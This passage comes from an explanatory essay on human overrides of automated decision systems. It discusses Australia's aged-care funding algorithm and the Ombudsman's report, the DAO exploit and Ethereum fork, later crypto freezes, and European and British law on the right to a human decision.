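The clearest failures involve motor neurone disease (MND), which progressively paralyses people and can advance quickly. A form that records what someone can do today may be a poor guide to what she can do in four months, when her help is due to arrive. The charity MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued in April that investigators should examine the algorithm itself as well as the department's handling of complaints. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according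 to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

On 3 June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with MND. Kaplow's argument would support this remedy for a foreseeable problem. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, called it "a confession, not a reform". The change was still sensible, but it came seven months after the algorithm went live. With an override, an assessor could have acted in the first week. The pathway also covers only MND, so people with rarer illnesses that progress as fast have to wait until enough of them have complained.

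### The bill and the price of an override

In June Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let assessors change the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a new assessment. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it on 2 July with only the governing Labor Party opposed (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The House of Representatives has yet to vote on it.

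Rae said the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June. If the sum were a yearly cost and all of it went into packages, each person would get an average of A$15,000 to A$28,000 more, or one and a half to three classes, which is hard to believe. Spread over four years, it would be A$3,800 to A$7,000 per person per year, and assessors would have to raise about half of all packages by one class.

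Even that more modest reading implies that assessors disagree with the algorithm on a huge scale and nearly always want to give more. The government can take this as proof that assessors are too generous to be trusted with an override, while critics can see an official admission that the algorithm gives far less than trained clinicians think people need. Deciding between these interpretations would require a study of whether people do well on the amounts they get.

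Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill that would let assessors overturn a result they thought had under-identified a person's needs or priority. Allowing only upward overrides will raise spending even if assessors' mistakes are evenly spread, because their underestimates can't lower anyone's funding to offset their overestimates. With a fixed budget, that leaves less money for other people. The largest step between two classes, about A$20,000 a year, would cover nearly two packages in the lowest class, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June.

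That weakens the assumption, used in Ruth's favour in the first section, that paying someone too much is a fairly harmless error. But last year the government underspent its budget, and the providers' association Ageing Australia said its members could have taken on another 30,000 people. While there is money left over, an override takes much less from the next person in the queue than Rae suggested.

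### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The fullest account is EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The IAT applies fixed rules that anyone could in principle work through by hand, but Anderson found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produce a result. He called the IAT a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. Anderson welcomed the information about the funding algorithm that the department had published on 6 October, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. That is the right test, because a claimant who can recalculate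 her own class can see whether a problem came from a wrong answer or from the formula itself.

He also found that the department had given a misleading impression of its trials. Official statements suggested that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, but they concerned earlier versions and an earlier law, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. The department also had not checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications their contracts required. Unqualified assessors are a reason to distrust the answers going into the algorithm, and equally a reason to hesitate before giving every assessor an override.

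Anderson held that the department had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. The department is responsible for the lack of plain explanations, published rules and a clear route to review. But blaming it for the missing audit body seems a little harsh, since only the government as a whole could set one up.

The watchdog's harshest comments were about the law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and might still not. If he is right, the dispute over whether a statute, a rule or a user guide had banned overrides mattered in practice, because assessors were obeying a ban whose basis the department could not clearly explain.

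The same newspaper reports that Anderson thought many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate, but his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. His evidence on outcomes came from complaints, which show that bad results occur and can be serious, but not whether the algorithm misclassifies 2% of people or 30%. Any calculation of whether overrides help depends heavily on that rate. The report gives much stronger evidence that the department lacked good reason to trust the system.

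The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations would change the law to let a delegate replace the algorithm's result with her own decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first ground limits her discretion because she would have to say what was clinically wrong. The second hardly limits it, since more funding is nearly always in a person's interests and a delegate who applied the words literally could raise almost anyone's funding. Parliament could keep most of the benefit with less risk by requiring her to name a fact that the form had missed or misjudged.

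The department "noted" the recommendation, which commits it to nothing, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

### Escalation instead of an override

That procedure dates from the morning of the Senate vote. Facing defeat, Rae promised that delegates would be able to escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could use discretion that delegates lack. Rae expected this to matter only for a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs". Three weeks earlier, the government had left human oversight out of a review of how the tool sets priorities (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*).

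The government announced details on 16 October and expects the escalation route, for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. Accounts differ on how far people will be able to intervene. Ageing Australia understood in July that the law would allow human intervention in both funding and priority when a result was clearly incorrect. Liao describes a pathway in which assessors can change the inputs but the algorithm still determines funding. If Liao is right, escalation will be an error check like the one introduced earlier in the year, which lets delegates return a form to the assessor when they spot a mistake, and it would not help someone whose form was accurate.

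If senior officials can replace the result, escalation has several advantages. A small team can compare cases, so it should be more consistent than assessors spread across Australia. It would also keep written reasons in one place, where auditors can read them and the people who maintain the algorithm can see which facts it keeps missing. A delegate who has to make a case to someone else will probably do so only when the result looks badly wrong. In the calculation from the first section, that means reviewers replace fewer correct results with wrong ones, which matters most if the algorithm is fairly accurate.

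The drawbacks are that the decision is delayed and that the official who makes it will see a file, whereas the assessor may have spent three hours with the person. The mid-Atlantic bail judges, by contrast, made their poor overrides after hearings of under five minutes. An assessor knows far more about her client than those judges did about their defendants, though no study has tested whether she uses that knowledge well. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

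The head of the department is also responsible for the algorithm and its budget, so has reasons to find that few circumstances are exceptional. The office could also receive too many cases. If assessors again complete 200,000 assessments a year and escalate only one in a hundred, it will receive eight cases every working day. The Act lets the System Governor delegate powers, so a larger team could handle them. But the more people share the power, the closer escalation comes to being the override that the government wanted to avoid.

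It is also unclear what the older person can do if the delegate refuses to escalate. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan sensible but wants independent advocates involved and the route to an appeal clarified. Anderson doubted that escalation would be enough.

A Senate committee examining Support at Home also recommended changing the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that this was one of 19 recommendations in the committee's interim report in late November. The committee wanted a human to be able to step in at the point of assessment. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reported that the senators thought the government's new mechanism for people with complex needs was too inflexible at that stage. The committee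 extended its inquiry to November 2027, and Labor's senators declined to comment before the final report.

An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. It could measure how often the algorithm's results differ from expert opinion, a figure missing from the debate so far. Experienced clinicians could classify a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. Ordinary assessors could record what they would have chosen in every case and why, without changing anybody's funding. The reviewers could then check whether assessors object in the cases where the algorithm differs from the experts. If the objections turned out to be random, the government would have a much better argument against an override than its figures on old packages.

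### Computer-generated disability plans

Australia is having a similar argument about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with lasting disabilities. The scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Critics call it "robo-planning". As in Support at Home, a human interview is followed by a calculated sum. In November 2026, Weisenberger still treated the two schemes as a single problem in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*.

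The reasons for standard budgets are much the same as in aged care, since two planners can give similar people very different sums. But disability may be harder to fit into a formula, because the scheme covers children as well as adults, and two people with the same diagnosis may need quite different things if one wants to finish school and the other wants to keep a job. Much will depend on whether planners are allowed to change the budget the tool produces, and on whether an appeal body can change it or can only order the agency to run the tool again.

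A separate dispute in 2026 concerned who can enter the scheme. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Submission to the Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Anderson warned that a new bill could lead to unfair refusals for people who cannot afford suitable treatment or who live too far from it. He argued that the health system may offer a treatment in theory that the applicant cannot get in practice. An override for planners would not fix this, because the fault would lie in the entry conditions, and an official who applied them faithfully would refuse the same people.

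## The DAO: a contract with no override, and how it was undone

The DAO was an investment fund run by a fixed program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and nobody had the power to change what the program did with the money. A public database of AI failures includes it, although it was not an AI system. Unlike MiDAS, Robodebt and Support at Home, it had no government owner that could switch it off, so it is the purest test of enforcement that no official can stop. In June 2016 an attacker used the program to take about a third of the fund. Less than five weeks later, the people who ran Ethereum took the money back.

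### Programs that hold money

A blockchain is a shared ledger of who owns what. Thousands of computers keep copies of it and follow the same rules to agree on each change, so their owners do not need to know or trust each other. Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments in a currency called ether. It also stores programs, known as *smart contracts*, which can hold ether and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Programmers can't alter a smart contract once it is running unless they included a way to change it.

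A farmer could buy drought insurance in this form. The insurer puts 10,000 into the contract and the farmer puts in 500. If a particular weather station records less than 100 mm of rain between April and June, the program pays everything to the farmer, and otherwise it pays everything to the insurer.

The arrangement is attractive because neither side has to trust anyone to settle the claim. An insurance company can delay payment, and its staff can favour a friend or take a bribe. The program treats every farmer alike and already holds the money, so a farmer knows she will be paid if the rain fails. A benefits agency that abolishes overrides still asks the public to trust whoever maintains its software. A smart contract that nobody can alter removes the need for that trust too. But somebody still has to report the rainfall, and a dishonest farmer could bribe that person.

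### How the attacker drained the fund

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Investors exchanged ether for tokens and could vote on which projects the fund should finance. An investor who disagreed with the majority could *split*, moving her share into a new fund that ran the same code. The attacker exploited this option, which was there to protect outvoted investors.

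To split an investor's share into a new fund, the program calculated the share from her recorded balance, moved that much ether to the new fund, paid her any reward she was owed, and then set her balance to zero. The error was setting the balance to zero last. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which starts running when the payment arrives. The attacker had the reward sent to a program that responded by requesting the same split again. Because the balance had not yet been set to zero, the fund paid the same share a second time. Osterrieder (2025) compares this to pressing "withdraw" repeatedly on a cash machine that has not yet updated your balance.

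Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker is entitled to 10.

| Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether moved to the new fund so far | Ether left in The DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Second request, before the first has finished | 10 | 20 | 980 |
| Third request, before the second has finished | 10 | 30 | 970 |
| The requests stop and all three splits finish | 0 | 30 | 970 |

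An honest investor would have left with 10 ether. The attacker also found a way to repeat the sequence by moving the tokens to a second account just before the program set the balance to zero, then moving them back. The attack on 17 June took about 3.6 million ether, worth about $53 million at the time, according to WithSecure Labs (2016).

The programmer Peter Vessenes had publicly warned about this kind of error on 9 June. Three days later Stephan Tual, whose company Slock.it promoted The DAO, announced that no funds were at risk, according to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016). The developers had corrected the error in a planned update, according to Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016), but they could not simply install it in the running contract. The update would not have been enough anyway, because a similar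 attack still worked against it. Reviewers had tended to check each function separately, but the danger came from how two of them worked together.

### What the delay made possible

The attacker could not spend the ether at once, because nobody could withdraw anything from a new fund during its creation period of about four weeks. The rule was presumably meant to give new funds time to get started, but it also left the stolen ether where everyone could see it. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), published on the day of the attack, Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, told users that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days.

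A group of friendly hackers used the time to drain the rest of The DAO by the same method before the attacker or an imitator could. The ether they took had originally been worth around $100 million, according to Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer-security researchers. But they had moved it into another fund running the same faulty code, so they couldn't just hand it back.

Buterin's notice also proposed a *soft fork*, in which *miners*, whose computers then added new entries to the ledger, would reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or the funds split from it. Two days before the plan was due to start, the researchers published a flaw in it. A miner has to run a transaction to learn what it does, and earns no fee for one it rejects. Anyone could therefore have swamped the miners with long, useless calculations that ended by interacting with The DAO. Hacking Distributed's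 *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same weakness would affect any attempt to block transactions based on what they do. The developers abandoned the soft fork while there was still time to try something else.

So the delay kept the theft reversible while people worked out how to undo it. Other systems could use a delay in the same way, provided it applies to the outcome that is harder to undo. If Ruth's agency waited 27 days before a cancellation took effect, she could produce her payroll record before the April rent was due, but the same wait before every payment would put her in arrears.

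### Was the code the agreement?

In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker denied that there had been any theft. The writer claimed to have read the code, found that it rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether, Fortune reported. The argument had some basis, because under The DAO's own terms the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

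One can defend the code without sympathising with the attacker. If a majority can take ether from someone whose conduct it dislikes, everyone else's ether is safe only while the majority tolerates their conduct. Opponents of the rescue made this argument in a declaration published under the name Ethereum Classic. They asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?", given that people around the world have different laws and beliefs.

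On the other side, Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* treated the attacker's payout as an overpayment caused by a code error. Courts commonly let people recover money paid by mistake, and a customer who receives double from a cash machine does not get to keep the extra. Nobody who read the split function could have thought it was meant to pay the same share hundreds of times.

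The mistake looks like the version of Ruth's case in which her employer's software reports one wage twice, except that Ruth's benefit rules exist separately from the program. If the code is the whole agreement, nothing outside it could show that it is wrong, which is the danger noted in the baseball case.

Calling the payout an error is more convincing than calling it a reward, but that does not settle who should have the power to correct it. Todd (2016) objected in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that The DAO only ran on Ethereum and that nobody had attacked Ethereum itself, though he thought the way the attack happened raised serious questions about Ethereum's security. If The DAO and Ethereum are separate, a rescue makes the whole network responsible for one project's faulty contract.

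### Who took the decision

The remaining option was a *hard fork*, a change that computers running the old software cannot accept, so everyone has to choose which version to run. The developers wrote a special instruction into the new version. At entry 1,920,000 in the ledger, it would move about 12 million ether, roughly 15% of all ether, from The DAO and the funds split from it into a refund contract. Investors could then collect one ether for every 100 tokens.

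The fork did not undo anybody else's transactions, although Fortune (2016) later described it as a rollback. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the change, notes that the fork left Ethereum's general rules as they were and only moved balances. The fork was therefore an override in a single case, even though it required a new version of the software.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development, said the decision did not belong to it or to any other single body. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) announced on 15 July that an online poll called Carbonvote would determine whether the network's main software adopted the fork by default. Votes were weighted by how much ether each voter held. The encyclopedia entry *Ethereum Classic* reports that 87% of the votes favoured the fork, but that holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part. A quarter of the yes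 votes came from one address. Without that address, the share in favour would still have been about 84%, so low turnout is the more serious weakness.

An opinion article in Bitcoin Magazine complained that voters had less than 24 hours. It also pointed to conflicts of interest, since former Ethereum developers had founded The DAO and several people at the Foundation owned DAO tokens. Investors could vote for their own refund.

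Miners then chose which version to run. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of them followed the fork on 20 July and that the refund contract had already returned about 4.5 million ether. The 85% overstates support for the rescue, because miners who stayed on the losing side risked earning coins that nobody wanted. Members of one mining pool voted 65% against the fork, but the pool joined it because the other large pools had.

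The minority kept running the old ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether, and named it Ethereum Classic. Its declaration states that "code is law" and allows changes to the software only for technical repairs and improvements. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on both ledgers (Buterin, 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*), so dissenters could use the ledger whose rules they preferred. Most dissenters have no such choice. Robodebt's recipients, for example, could not switch to a benefits system with different rules.

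But Ethereum Classic, whose supporters had split off to keep transactions irreversible, attracted far fewer miners, which made it cheaper for an attacker to control most of the mining power. In August 2020 attackers did so three times and reversed transactions.

### An override for some losses

The DAO had no planned override, but it ran on computers whose owners could agree to change the ledger. They had to improvise the procedure while the money was at risk. Changing the ledger took 33 days and a failed first attempt, and it split the network in two.

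Few people who lose ether can expect this much effort to recover it. One user asked, half seriously, whether ether he had lost through his own faulty contract could be recovered the same way. In November 2017 a user destroyed code that many Parity digital wallets depended on, leaving more than 500,000 ether stuck, and Ethereum did not fork to release it. According to *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, a project guide updated in October 2025, the community now has a policy of not intervening over contract bugs or lost funds. Nobody knows whether it would keep to that policy if 15% of all ether were at stake, as it was with The DAO.

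However, the size of a loss does not by itself explain who gets rescued. Robodebt wrongly claimed far more money than the DAO attacker took, and it ran for four years. The DAO's investors lost their money in one day and could see exactly where it was, and some of them worked with the people who could return it. The people Robodebt pursued received separate letters at home and did not know each other.

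This is a strong argument for planning an override even when a system's designers hope never to need one. If the harm is visible enough, or the victims have enough influence, somebody will probably find a way round the rule. Jharkhand's exemptions for ration dealers and Australia's pathway for motor neurone disease were both improvised like this. A supporter of rigid rules could reply that improvised overrides are so difficult that people rarely use them, whereas a convenient one invites constant requests. But that difficulty favours victims who can make themselves heard over those with the best case for an override.

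Some people proposed safeguards at once. In June 2016, a lawyer with technical training argued on the Hacking Distributed blog that smart contracts need escape hatches and explained how to build them (*Posts from June 2016*, 2016). Buterin advised developers to keep most contracts below about $10 million until they had better tools. Such a cap limits the damage from an error without giving anyone an override power they could abuse.

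### Freezes in 2025 and 2026

Overrides on blockchains have since become faster and more routine. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker had moved around $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's *validators*, the operators who approve its transactions, froze the remaining $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The validators ignored every transaction from the attacker's addresses. This avoids the flaw in Ethereum's soft fork, because a validator can read the sender's address without running the transaction.

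The validators then voted on a software upgrade that would take back the frozen money without the attacker's signature. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) reported that validators representing 90.9% of the *stake*, the coins that holders commit to validators, voted yes. The vote ended a week after the theft. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

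Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, gives emergency powers to a 12-member security council. In April 2026 thieves took at least $293 million from a service called Kelp. Three days later, nine council members voted to move 30,766 ether linked to the theft, worth about $71 million, into a wallet that only Arbitrum's wider governance process could open, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). One user asked how anybody could still call the network decentralised. Griff Green, a council member, answered such critics by describing hours of technical, practical, ethical and political debate.

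A single company can act faster than either group. Tether issues USDT, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and can freeze the tokens at any address. After an attack on the Binance exchange on 29 October 2026, Tether said it had frozen more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026).

| Case | Who intervened | What they stopped | Timing |
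|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Developers, ether holders and miners | About 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had moved | Fork after 33 days |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | $162 million of $223 million | Vote ended after 7 days |
| Kelp, 2026 | Arbitrum's security council | About $71 million of at least $293 million | Frozen after 3 days |
| Binance, 2026 | Tether | More than $1.5 billion | Frozen within 30 minutes |

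A standing power can also help with losses too small to justify splitting a blockchain in two. Tether says it has helped American agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about 1.6 billion USDT, an average of roughly $450,000 each, though a few very large wallets probably pull the average up.

These cases show that a base network, a network built on top of another and an individual token can all have such powers. Individual contracts can too. A developer who wants to be able to correct mistakes often puts the money in one program and the rules in another, and keeps an *upgrade key*, a secret code that lets its holder replace the rules. A *pause key* only lets its holder stop payments. The cases above all come from well-known thefts, so we can't tell from them what share of contracts have either key. But someone who uses a smart contract today can't assume that it has no override, and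 should find out who, if anyone, holds the keys.

### Who holds the key

On 13 April 2025 someone used a compromised administrator's key to create about 111.8 million tokens on ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, according to a proposal published by ZK Nation. The hacker later returned assets under a negotiated settlement. This attack would have been impossible on a contract without such a key, though that contract might have had other flaws.

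A government can also put pressure on a keyholder. Tether says it works with more than 360 law-enforcement agencies in 73 countries. In April 2026, acting on information from American authorities, it froze $344 million held at addresses that the US Treasury publicly linked to Iran's central bank the next day. Supporters of the sanctions will call this cooperation, but a government with worse aims could demand the same from any company within its reach. An owner whose tokens Tether froze by mistake would have to persuade the company or a court to release them.

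Giving a large group the power to override does not remove the risk of abuse. In 2022 the Juno blockchain's community considered cutting the balance of one very large holder, whom others accused of collecting more than his share of a free distribution. CoinDesk (2022) explained that this would require a hard fork much like Ethereum's. Unlike the DAO attacker, he had not drained anybody's fund, and the people deciding whether to take his tokens owned the same currency and could gain from his loss.

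Splitting a key among several people makes it harder to steal. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being hacked in a given year, a system with one keyholder is compromised about once every 20 years. If a thief needs nine of 12 keys and the risks are independent, the chance in a given year is less than one in a billion. In practice the risks are not independent, because the keyholders may use the same software, live under the same government or trust the same forged message. One successful attack could then capture most of the keys.

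The risk also depends on what the key can do. A bribed or hacked holder of an upgrade key can take everything in the contract, whereas the holder of a pause key can only stop payments. Stopping payments can still do serious harm, as in Ruth's case, but most of the harm ends when somebody lifts the pause. Sui and Arbitrum both froze the money first and left its return to a later, wider decision. A contract could separate the two steps in the same way, by letting a few people pause payments for several days but requiring a much larger group and a public waiting period before anyone can move the money.

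## The legal right to a human decision in Europe and Britain

European law starts from the principle that a computer should not make important decisions about people by itself, whereas Australia's aged-care scheme forbids delegates to replace the algorithm's result. A French law of 1978 stopped officials and companies from judging someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and the European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995. The current version of the EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018.

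### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit or refusing a loan counts, while recommending a film normally doesn't. The article covers fixed-rule programs as well as machine learning.

There are three exceptions. A computer may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

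Public agencies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. If Ruth's parliament had authorised automatic cancellation of housing benefit, her access to a human would depend largely on that statute. Even the listed safeguards would only let her appeal, because the organisation may wait for her to ask before involving a human.

Article 22 can require a person to review her case, but it does not give that person discretion. The reviewer would also have to apply the same benefit rules, so he would confirm the cancellation in the payday version of her case.

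Organisations can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision, so many disputes are about how much that person must do. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's removal of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

### When a score counts as the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

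In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could point to an employee who had approved it, and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The customer would have no right to an explanation from the only company that knew how the score worked.

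The court did not say how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Reliance is a matter of degree, as the American bail cases illustrate, although the GDPR doesn't apply to them. The mid-Atlantic judges released more than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, so it is hard to say that the tool decided those cases. But they mostly made worse choices than the tool. A test based on reliance can therefore be stricter on an organisation that sensibly follows a good score than on one whose staff depart from it for bad reasons.

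### Discretion in Germany and Estonia

Since 2017 German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions only where the law leaves the authority no discretion and no room for assessment. If someone submits information that the program cannot process, such as a letter explaining unusual circumstances, the authority must consider it separately. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of several legal systems, places Germany near the strict end of the range.

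This division fits the arguments for rigid rules quite well. When the law has already fixed the answer, an official can make mistakes or do favours but cannot legitimately change the result. Somebody has to judge the case if the law asks what is "appropriate". On Ferrari Zumbini's reading, any room for judgement requires a human. That requirement would have ruled out MiDAS's automatic findings that people had lied on purpose.

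Ruth's cancellation would probably pass the German test, since her benefit rule specifies an amount and a calendar month. An official would have to read her letter about the two paydays but would have no power to act on it. Robodebt is a more serious problem for the German approach, because testing whether a statute leaves discretion does not show whether an agency's program follows the statute. Calculating how much a person should have received was mostly arithmetic, with little discretion, but the program did the wrong arithmetic.

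A legislature can also make more decisions suitable for automation by removing discretion from the statute. Replacing "unable to afford the rent" with "earning less than 900 a month" lets a program decide, but it can produce the wrong result for people with unusual paydays.

Ferrari Zumbini describes Estonia's approach as a compromise in which automation can be extensive, but a human must take over when the system cannot protect important values. The leading case concerned logging. Landowners must notify the Environmental Board before felling trees, and the board's automated "expert system" issued tens of thousands of permits a year, some within seconds. In 2021 it issued four clear-cutting permits near the village of Päraküla, in a core area of the country's *green network*, which links natural habitats.

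By law, the board had to check whether logging would harm the network. The local authority's plan set no specific conditions for protecting this area, so the board had broad discretion over how to do so. But according to *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, a presentation by the Estonian Supreme Court judge Ivo Pilving, nobody had programmed the system to consider the network's requirements, so it issued permits as if the land were ordinary forest.

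A local association lost in two lower courts but won in Estonia's Supreme Court on 28 September 2023 (Climate Litigation Database). The court held that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its system's decisions and must keep the underlying data accurate, complete and up to date. A human has to take part if the available technology can't meet the legal requirements, ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reported. The judges did not stop all logging in the green network, because protecting the network did not require a complete ban.

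In Pilving's summary of the principle, authorities may automate standard discretionary decisions, but a human official must handle complex or atypical ones. Estonia therefore permits some automation that Germany forbids. This is practical because thousands of ordinary logging requests may call for the same judgement, and an official who copied it out each time would add little.

The difficulty is deciding which cases are atypical. The board could have entered the green network on its map and sent every request inside it to an official. But this fix doesn't work for circumstances no one has foreseen. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns against assuming that systems will hand over such cases. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system may not detect when a case is beyond its limits, and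 that even one that detects uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case on. The logging program had no information indicating that anything was missing.

People outside the agency can notice what the program misses if they hear about the decision in time. The Supreme Court also faulted the board for not telling the public about the logging requests before it issued permits, and suggested allowing a week or ten days for objections. As in the DAO case, a delay is useful before an irreversible act, because canceling a permit does not restore an old forest that has already been cut. In another dispute, over clear-cutting in a wooded park inside a settlement, the Supreme Court held that an ordinary resident could challenge somebody else's permit, according to RASK, the resident's law firm.

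A program can also block a case before anyone decides it. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through the Estonian police website but could not get the required psychiatrist's certificate in time, and the online form would not accept an incomplete application. The Supreme Court excused his lateness because the law required the police to accept such an application and set a deadline for the missing document. According to Pilving, the majority did not find the website's design unlawful, while a dissenting opinion argued that such sites should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent's remedy is better for later applicants, who may not be able to take their cases to the Supreme Court.

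### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards. They have to tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

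Two restrictions remain. To make decisions based on sensitive data, an organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Organisations also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which they do not have to weigh the effect on individuals.

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains how it would apply this test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The organisation must meet these conditions for every decision, so checking only a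 sample is not enough.

People who design the system don't count as human involvement, because their work ends long before the individual case is decided. Nor do people who only enter data. By this standard, Australia's aged-care funding decisions would be solely automated, even though assessors spend hours filling in the form and a delegate signs the result.

The guidance may also exempt some fixed-rule programs. It defines a decision as something that requires an evaluation or analysis of personal information, rather than automatically applying a simple rule that a human has already set. The ICO's example of such a rule is a shop accepting only certain payment cards.

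Nobody needs a right to contest that, but a housing agency could describe its limit of 900 in the same way and claim that a human made Ruth's decision when drafting the rule. That claim might fail, because the guidance names refusal of a public benefit as a significant decision. However, the guidance's fuller example is a benefit calculated by profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Much of the harm in Michigan and Australia came from fixed rules that looked simple and produced false results. If the final guidance doesn't make clear whether the safeguards cover such rules, some of the systems that most need them could lack them.

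### Why rejected applicants get less attention

Recruitment shows how difficult it is to have a human decide every case. The ICO studied 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported managers' decisions. The evidence suggested that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

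A typical hiring tool scores each candidate for "fit" based on their answers to an application form or skills test. In the ICO's case study, the tool sorts candidates into green, amber and red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she looks at the green candidates first, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

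The same hiring round can therefore include human decisions for successful candidates and automated ones for the rest. Suppose that 200 people apply and the tool marks 120 of them red, of whom 12 would have done the job well. A manager who reads only the other 80 applications can correct inclusion errors, where the tool overrated a candidate, but she will not see the 12 exclusion errors.

Reading all 120 red applications for five minutes each would take ten hours, and employers bought the tool to save that time. The ICO lets them either provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Admitting it may help candidates more than pretending that someone read their answers, because a rejected candidate who believes a manager has already considered her application has less reason to ask for a human review.

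### Oversight under the EU AI Act

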